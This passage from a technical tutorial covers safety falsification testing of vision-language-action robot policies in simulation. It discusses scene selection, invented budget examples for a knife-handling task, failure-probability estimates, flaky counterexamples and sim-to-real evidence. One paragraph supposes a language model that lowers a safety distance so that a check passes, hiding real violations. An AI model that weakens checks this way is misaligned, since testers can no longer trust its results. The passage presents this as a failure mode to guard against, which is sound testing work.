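*VLAMotor* (Liao, Ren and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, uses its language model only after a test has failed. It takes test scenes from VLATest's random generator and selects the ones that look most likely to fail. GPT-5-mini then examines each failed run and picks from 16 repair skills, such as grasping again or changing the gripper's width. Conventional software carries out the repair in simulation, and VLATest's checker tests whether it worked. Successful repairs become training data for the policy.

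The selection step is interesting in its own right, since it could also rank a language model's proposals. It uses the policy's internal activations to find the training examples most similar to a new scene. It then measures how well the policy's chosen action a agrees with the expert actions aⱼ in those examples:

S = Σ wⱼ exp(−‖a − aⱼ‖²/γ) / Σ wⱼ, where wⱼ = exp(−dⱼ/τ).

Here dⱼ is the distance to example j, and γ and τ set how quickly agreement and weight fall off. The method favours scenes with high uncertainty, −log S, and then removes scenes that are very similar to each other.

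Suppose a scene has two neighbours at distances 0.1 and 0.3, and τ is 0.1. Their shares of the weight are 0.88 and 0.12. If the policy's action has agreement scores of 0.9 and 0.2 with them, S is 0.82 and the uncertainty is 0.20. Adding 0.4 to both distances leaves S and the uncertainty unchanged, because both weights shrink by the same factor. For policies with continuous actions, such as π0.5, this version of the score therefore measures disagreement with the nearest examples more than distance from the training data. A very unfamiliar scene can get a low uncertainty if the policy's action matches those of its neighbours. The method also needs the training data and access to the policy's activations, which an outside tester may not have.

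Liao and colleagues ran 1,200 tests on three models and found 1,108 failures. π0.5 failed 385 of its 400 tests. The researchers traced 58 of the 92 passed tests to VLATest's generator, which had supplied too many scenes unlikely to cause a failure. Better ranking can't fix this, because it only chooses among the scenes the generator supplies.

The high failure rates are weak evidence of the search's quality. On the two models that VLATest also supports, VLATest's random scenes led to failure in 83.6% of 800 tests, and VLAMotor raised this to 90.4%. There is no such comparison for π0.5. VLAMotor improved variety more clearly. Its tests covered 82.7% of possible trajectories by VLATest's measure, compared with 63.8% for VLATest.

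The repairs had a larger effect. After training on them, the three models passed 683 of 1,200 new tests, while the original models had passed 92 of theirs. On a real Franka arm, π0.5 went from 0 to 46 successes in 80 trials. A language model may therefore help fix a policy even when random scenes are enough to make it fail.

### An invented budget for the knife task

Suppose a tester asks for ten proposals for the knife task. The checks reject three, and the other seven get ten screening runs each. The three with the smallest margins on the 0.15 m safety rule then get 50 runs each with a guided search. The table shows invented results for the first stage.

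| Proposal | Result of the checks | Smallest safety margin | Tasks finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand reaches into the open drawer | Accepted | 0.01 m | 7 of 10 |
| Toaster hides the hand from the camera | Accepted | 0.03 m | 8 of 10 |
| Hand reaches for the cup, knife on the left | Accepted | 0.05 m | 8 of 10 |
| Knife has a slippery handle | Accepted | 0.18 m | 5 of 10 |
| Second knife lies beside the first | Accepted | 0.22 m | 6 of 10 |
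| Lamp shines on the blade | Accepted | 0.31 m | 2 of 10 |
| Person wipes the far end of the counter | Accepted | 0.40 m | 9 of 10 |
| Hand reaches for a mug, knife on the left | Rejected: same event as with the cup | – | – |
| Tea towel covers the blade | Rejected: no cloth in the simulator | – | – |
| Pan fills the drawer | Rejected: no room for the knife | – | – |

Screening takes 7 × 10 = 70 runs and the search takes 3 × 50 = 150, for a total of 220. If each run takes 40 seconds to compute, the whole round takes about 2 hours and 27 minutes. Four such rounds would fit in a ten-hour night, ignoring the language model's time.

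Rejecting three proposals saves 30 screening runs, or 20 minutes. It can save more if the score combines safety and task completion, because impossible tasks then tend to look promising. The robot would fail every run of the pan proposal, which would reach the second stage and use another 50 runs. The lamp proposal would probably reach the second stage too, although the robot never came near the hand. Ranking by the safety margin alone avoids advancing proposals just because the task is impossible.

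Ten runs are too few to rank proposals by their number of violations. If 2% of a proposal's scenes lead to a violation, ten random runs have about an 82% chance of producing none. Fifty random runs have a 64% chance of producing at least one, and a guided search might do better. Margins are more informative than counts, but a tester who ranks by margin can still miss a failure that occurs only in a narrow range of positions. The tester could therefore give one of the three places in the second stage to a proposal drawn at random from the rest.

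It's also worth doing a one-time comparison with another 220 runs, using proposals that a program fills in at random from the template's lists. If these lead to as many distinct violations as the language model's proposals, the model isn't contributing anything.

### How the combination fails

Near-duplicate proposals are the most likely problem. Mughees and colleagues remove repeated goals by comparing hashes, which catches exact copies but not paraphrases. *Teach-to-Crash* (2026) replaces a genetic search for car crashes with a language model and relies on prompt instructions to keep its scenarios varied.

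Varied descriptions do not guarantee varied movements. RVSG's descriptions were more varied than the baseline's in all 15 combinations of route and requirement, but its simulated movements were more varied in only seven. The log should therefore include a measure of how much the recorded paths of the knife and the hand differ between proposals. Proposals with different descriptions but nearly identical paths are duplicates, as reaching for a cup and reaching for a mug would be in the budget above.

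A numerical search can also produce duplicates. In the Q-DEG paper's comparison, plain CMA-ES tended to settle on a few kinds of scene that caused the most failures. Q-DEG instead divides scenes into cells according to the policy's internal activations at the start of a run, and rewards the search for finding failures in cells where it has found few. The same system could count how many cells each proposal reaches.

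The simulator can't simulate some hazards. If its library has no cloth, a check can reject a proposed tea towel and name the missing object. A worse problem is a hazard that the simulator accepts but that has no effect. For example, a proposal for a wet counter might make the surface shinier but leave the friction unchanged. The robot would then pass, and the log would list a wet counter among the conditions tested. To detect this, the tester can repeat a few runs with the same numbers but without the hazard. If the margins differ by no more than they do between repeats of an unchanged scene, the hazard probably had no effect.

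The language model may also weaken a requirement to make it fit the scene. Suppose it proposes a scene in which the hand starts 0.12 m from the blade, and the check reports a violation of the 0.15 m minimum distance. The model can remove the error by moving the hand or by lowering the minimum to 0.10 m, which would hide real violations. If it lowers the minimum, the log will show the limit changing between two versions of the proposal, and some saved runs that passed will fail when rescored with the original rule.

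The monitor can prevent this by always joining the model's requirements to the approved ones with "and". An added requirement can then make the test stricter but never more lenient. The approved requirements should still have their own score, for the reasons given earlier.

A requirement can also remove the danger by changing the scene. In *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a language model to draft requirements and a solver to compute the cars' paths from them. They found that a clause meant to keep the tested car safe could also push the attacking car away, so the dangerous event never happened. Each clause in their method therefore names the one road user whose path it may change, and a checker returns any violation to the model. In the knife task, the rule that protects the hand must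 not affect the hand's path.

Zeng and colleagues also judged the finished scenarios by criteria separate from the drafted requirements. The descriptions led to at least one scenario that met these criteria for 11 of 16 types of pre-crash situation. Without the separate criteria, scenarios would count as valid even if the requirement they met was badly drafted.

Finally, the search may use its runs on trivial task failures. In Q-DEG's tests, drawing all 25 numbers uniformly from their full ranges produced scenes so unusual that the policy π0-FAST almost never succeeded. After 3,200 runs, this baseline had found no scene in which the policy succeeded on some runs and failed on others. Q-DEG runs each scene four times and scores it zero if all four runs fail, which steers the search towards scenes in which the policy succeeds at least occasionally.

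That rule suits Q-DEG, which collects successful runs for further training, but it is risky for safety testing. A scene in which the robot hits the hand every time would score zero if the robot also never finished the task. Even a scene that the policy completes 10% of the time would score zero about two-thirds of the time. A scripted controller is a better test of whether the task is possible.

RedVLA sorts unsafe runs by whether the robot finished the task, only touched a relevant object, or did neither. Most fell into the first two groups. Tian and colleagues similarly found 82 runs that completed the task despite a safety violation. If a log for the knife task contains mostly runs in which the robot never lifted the knife, the search is finding trivial failures. Another sign of this is that the combined score keeps falling while the safety margin stays the same. The tester can then search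 on the safety margin alone and count only runs in which the robot picked up the knife.

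## Judging what the found failures show

A guided search that works well produces a high failure rate, because it picks scenes where the policy is predicted to fail. Kanwal and colleagues write that GR00T-N1.6's success rate "dropped" under FATE-VLA, but only the choice of scenes had changed. The model failed in 35.6% of randomly chosen scenes and 65.3% of those chosen by the guided search.

Guided failure rates can't be used to rank policies either. GR00T failed slightly less often than another model, EO-1, in random scenes (35.6% against 36.7%), but more often in scenes chosen by FATE-VLA's sorting method (65.3% against 60.0%), perhaps only because GR00T's failures were easier to predict. A fair comparison needs to test both policies on the same scenes, drawn without regard to either policy's results.

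### Turning found failures into a probability

A scenario program gives every region of scenes a probability, so a tester can work out how much each region adds to the overall failure rate:

P(failure) = sum over all regions of P(region) × P(failure in that region)

Suppose a search on the knife program finds most of its violations when the knife starts on the left, the hand starts moving between 5 and 6 seconds into the run, and the knife's angle lies within a certain 144-degree range. These conditions have probabilities of 1/2, 1/10 and 2/5, so the region has 2% of the program's probability. The tester then draws new scenes from this region, and half lead to a violation. The region therefore contributes 0.02 × 0.5, or 1 percentage point, to the program's overall violation probability, even if most of the search's own runs ended in a violation.

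The tester needs new scenes for this step because a boundary drawn tightly around known failures will always enclose a high share of failures among the scenes used to draw it. If the space outside the boundary holds 98% of the probability and 0.5% of random runs there fail, those failures add another 0.49 percentage points to the overall failure rate.

Importance sampling does the same calculation run by run. It weights each failure by the scene's probability under the program divided by its probability under the search. If half of 200 runs come from the 2% region, each of those runs has a weight of 0.02/0.5 = 0.04, and each run from elsewhere has a weight of 0.98/0.5 = 1.96. Fifty failures inside the region and none outside give an estimate of 50 × 0.04/200 = 1%. A single failure outside would raise the estimate to almost 2%, so the estimate can depend heavily on a few runs from regions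 the search rarely sampled.

The method is most useful when failures are rare. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) applies it to policies including one for the four-legged robot Go2 that failed in about 0.036% of runs. At that rate, random sampling would need roughly 2,800 runs per failure. Calculating the weights requires knowing how likely the search was to choose each scenario. This probability is known for searches such as the cross-entropy method, but FATE-VLA runs the best candidate from each batch, so there is no simple probability to divide by.

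Even a correct calculation gives only the failure rate under the program, and the program's ranges are often guesses. If the tester had let the hand start between 2 and 22 seconds instead of 2 and 12, the dangerous region would have 1% of the probability, and its contribution to the failure rate would halve without any change in the robot. The scale used for sampling also matters. *ROBOGATE* varies an object's mass from 0.05 to 2 kg on a logarithmic scale. Sampling uniformly on that scale would make about 38% of objects lighter than 0.2 kg, compared with 8% if the mass were sampled uniformly in kilograms. A tester should therefore report "about 1% under this program" and publish the program.

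### When a search finds nothing

If a policy fails with probability p, the chance that 200 independent random scenes produce no failure is (1 − p)²⁰⁰. This chance is 5% when p = 1 − 0.05^(1/200), or 1.49%. So if 200 runs produce no failures, the failure rate is at most about 1.5%, with 95% confidence. Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives nearly the same answer.

That bound is weak for a robot that handles knives. At a failure rate of 1.5%, a robot that put away one knife a day under these conditions would break the safety rule about five times a year. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs without a failure, or 17 hours at 20 seconds each.

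The bound also requires that every scene be an independent draw from the program, that every run use a new random seed, and that the monitor be correct. The tester must count all the runs, since someone who starts again after each failure will eventually get 200 clean runs in a row. If developers use those 200 scenes to improve the policy, the new version must be tested on new scenes.

A guided search that finds no failures gives no such bound, because it chooses each scene based on earlier results and may spend all 200 runs in one safe part of the space. A simple remedy is to reserve some runs for random scenes. If 50 of the 200 are random and none of those fails, those 50 alone bound the failure rate at 5.8%.

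*Part-X* (2021) describes the lack of guarantees as a major obstacle to using falsification in certification. Its algorithm estimates a bound on the probability that failures exist and identifies the regions where they may occur. The paper demonstrates the algorithm on standard mathematical test functions and a simulated F-16 aircraft.

### Checking each counterexample

A list of counterexamples usually mixes real weaknesses with chance events, simulator errors and duplicates. The tester can start by repeating each run with new random seeds. GR00T turns random noise into movements, so it may pass and fail in the same scene. For this reason, Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026) repeated tests 30 times by default in *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*. *Efficient and Effective Generation of Test Cases for Pedestrian Detection* (2021) also reports that many failures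 of the Apollo driving software were not completely reproducible with identical inputs.

If a failure never recurs in 30 repeats, its probability in that scene is likely below about 10%. The failure may still matter, because a robot that cuts someone in one run out of 20 is dangerous. The tester should leave the original run out of the estimate, since the search selected it for its bad result.

The next step is to change the scene slightly, for example by moving the knife 5 mm or delaying the hand by a tenth of a second. If the violation persists, it occurs across a range of similar scenes and will probably occur again. If it disappears when the knife moves by a hundredth of a millimetre, rounding in the physics engine may have caused it, although a failure caused by a weak grip can be almost as sensitive.

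Shortening the test can help a developer find the cause of a failure. Valle and colleagues start the test at later and later points and check whether the same failure still occurs. For example, if the blade comes too close to the hand at 8 seconds, a shortened knife test might start at 6 seconds with the knife already in the gripper. Their faster method runs each shortened test once and repeats it 30 times only if the result is promising. On three long tasks with GR00T N1.7, this took significantly less time than repeating every shortened test. Across a lift system, a wheeled robot and a robot arm, the shortened tests often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals. But the failure rates of shortened tests don't apply to the whole task, because a full run may only sometimes reach the state where the shortened test begins.

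The tester also has to look for errors in the simulation. Faults in the generated scene, such as overlapping objects, should show up in the recording as sudden movements before the robot touches anything. The tester can also rerun the test with a smaller simulation time step, since a real failure should usually recur.

Simulated images can also cause false failures. *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation* (Kim, Shenoy and colleagues, 2021) suggests searching real, labelled images for ones that match the Scenic program, then checking whether the vision system fails on those too. A solver determines whether the program could have produced each labelled scene. The method handles single moments, not whole runs, and the researchers tested it on road scenes. Applying it to kitchen scenes would need real images labelled with the position and angle of each object.

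Many of the remaining counterexamples will have the same cause. The tester can group them by features such as the object involved, the time of failure and the gripper's position. The number of groups depends on the method, so a count of "distinct failures" means little unless the report also states how they were grouped. When Valle and colleagues grouped the wheeled robot's failures, the standard K-means algorithm split failures that differed by only about 5 cm into three groups, while a Gaussian mixture model put them all in one.

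Finally, the tester should separate dangerous failures from harmless ones. *ROBOGATE* sorts failed pick-and-place runs into missed grasps, lost grips, collisions and timeouts. It treats any collision as a serious safety violation and a timeout as poor performance. A lost grip is harder to classify, because dropping a sponge is harmless but dropping a knife may not be. FATE-VLA's failure rates combine dangerous and harmless failures, because they are based only on whether the robot grasped and lifted the object. The tester should also check successful runs for danger.

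### How simulated failures held up on a test track

In an early study, *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) replayed simulated cases with a real self-driving car. They wrote a Scenic program in which a car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian crosses the road and stops partway. The program varied when the pedestrian set off (after 7 to 15 seconds), how far they walked before stopping (4 to 7 m), and how long they stopped (1 to 3 seconds). The centres of the car and the pedestrian had to stay more than 2.5 m apart. VerifAI sampled 1,294 tests from the program, and 2% violated this requirement.

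The researchers then ran seven cases on a track in California with a pedestrian dummy on a motorised platform. They chose the marginal cases because their settings were close to those of known failures.

| Result in simulation | Cases | Track runs | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Marginally safe | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Clearly safe | 2 | 5 | 0 |

Five of the eight runs based on simulated failures were unsafe on the track (62.5%), and the car hit the dummy in one of them. Of the 15 runs based on safe cases, 14 stayed safe (93.3%), so the simulation was useful for choosing what to test on the track. But eight runs of two hand-picked cases are too few to estimate how often simulated failures recur on the track. Even if the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 24% to 92%. The researchers also left out another group of simulated failures because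 the track equipment couldn't easily reproduce them.

The margin in simulation was a poor predictor of the margin on the track. The marginal case that became unsafe had a minimum distance of 5.85 m in simulation, larger than the 5.45 m of one clearly safe case, but only 1.94 m in one of its three track runs. Another marginal case had minimum distances ranging from 3.4 to 14.4 m over five runs. A scene's closeness to known failures may therefore be a better warning than the margin from a single run, which is another reason to test slightly altered scenes.

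The recordings also showed likely causes. In four of the six unsafe runs, the driving software planned badly, typically by switching between giving way and going ahead. In another, it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. In the run that ended in the collision, it failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. Setting up the track took about eight people half a day, and about 25 runs took another half-day, so a team can test only a few counterexamples this way.

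### Newer evidence from robot arms

*SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026) compared simulation with reality by testing five systems on a low-cost robot arm, using the same 45 layouts in both. Four were VLA models, and the fifth was a language-model agent that used one of them for grasping. The tasks included putting objects in a bin and placing one object between two others.

Of the 99 runs that failed in simulation, 89 also failed on the real arm (90%). Of the 126 that succeeded in simulation, 57 failed on the real arm (45%). For this arm, a failure in simulation predicted the real result better than a success did. But the real arm failed in 65% of all runs, so some of the agreement on failures is due to chance. The five systems ranked in the same order in simulation as on the real arm, but simulation overestimated their success rates by 9 to 31 percentage points. One reason was that the real bin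 was much lighter than the simulated one and easier to knock out of place.

Hickok's layouts came from a benchmark, not from a search for failures. A search tends to pick out runs where a simulator error or bad luck lowered the score, so its counterexamples may carry over less than 90% of the time. The failures in Hickok's layouts were also mostly task failures. For safety violations, Peng and colleagues report only partial agreement between their simulated tests and a real Franka arm.

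*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) comes closer to replaying failures found by a search. The researchers edited hazards into images of a scene and used a video model to predict what the robot would do. In one case, they told the robot to grab a red block quickly, and its gripper touched a person's hand. When they rebuilt such scenes with real props, they observed the unsafe behaviours the video model had predicted. For the knife task, a team could rebuild the scene with a blunt dummy knife and an artificial hand.

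### What to report

*Property-Based Testing in Simulation for Verifying Robot Action Execution in Tabletop Manipulation* (2021) describes a tool that automatically writes a report for each test. The report records the test's parameters, duration and history, how often it succeeded, whether repeated runs gave the same result, and where they failed. In one example, four navigation runs failed, three because an obstacle blocked the robot and one because of a software error. A report should count software errors separately because they aren't failures of the policy.

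A falsification report also has to present random and guided results separately. For the knife task, an invented summary might read: "In 200 random scenes from the attached program, the blade came within 0.15 m of the hand three times (1.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.3% to 4.3%). A guided search of another 150 runs found 41 violations, which we sorted into four groups." Another team would need the following to repeat the work.

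| Item | What to include |
|---|---|
| Policy | Exact version, training data for the tested tasks, and settings that affect randomness |
| Scenario program | Full code, the version of Scenic, and the reason for each range |
| Simulator | Version, time step, object models, masses, friction and the interface code |
| Requirement | The formula, the monitor's code, and the runs used to check it |
| Search | Method, settings, random seeds and total number of runs |
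| Excluded runs | Number of rejected scenes, software errors and invalid runs, with reasons |
| Results | Failures and total runs, separately for random and guided scenes, plus the margins |
| Counterexamples | Saved scene, seed and recording of each, with the number of repeats that failed |
| Grouping and severity | The rule for grouping duplicates and the definition of a dangerous failure |
| Tests on a real robot | How the team chose the cases, and the result of every run |
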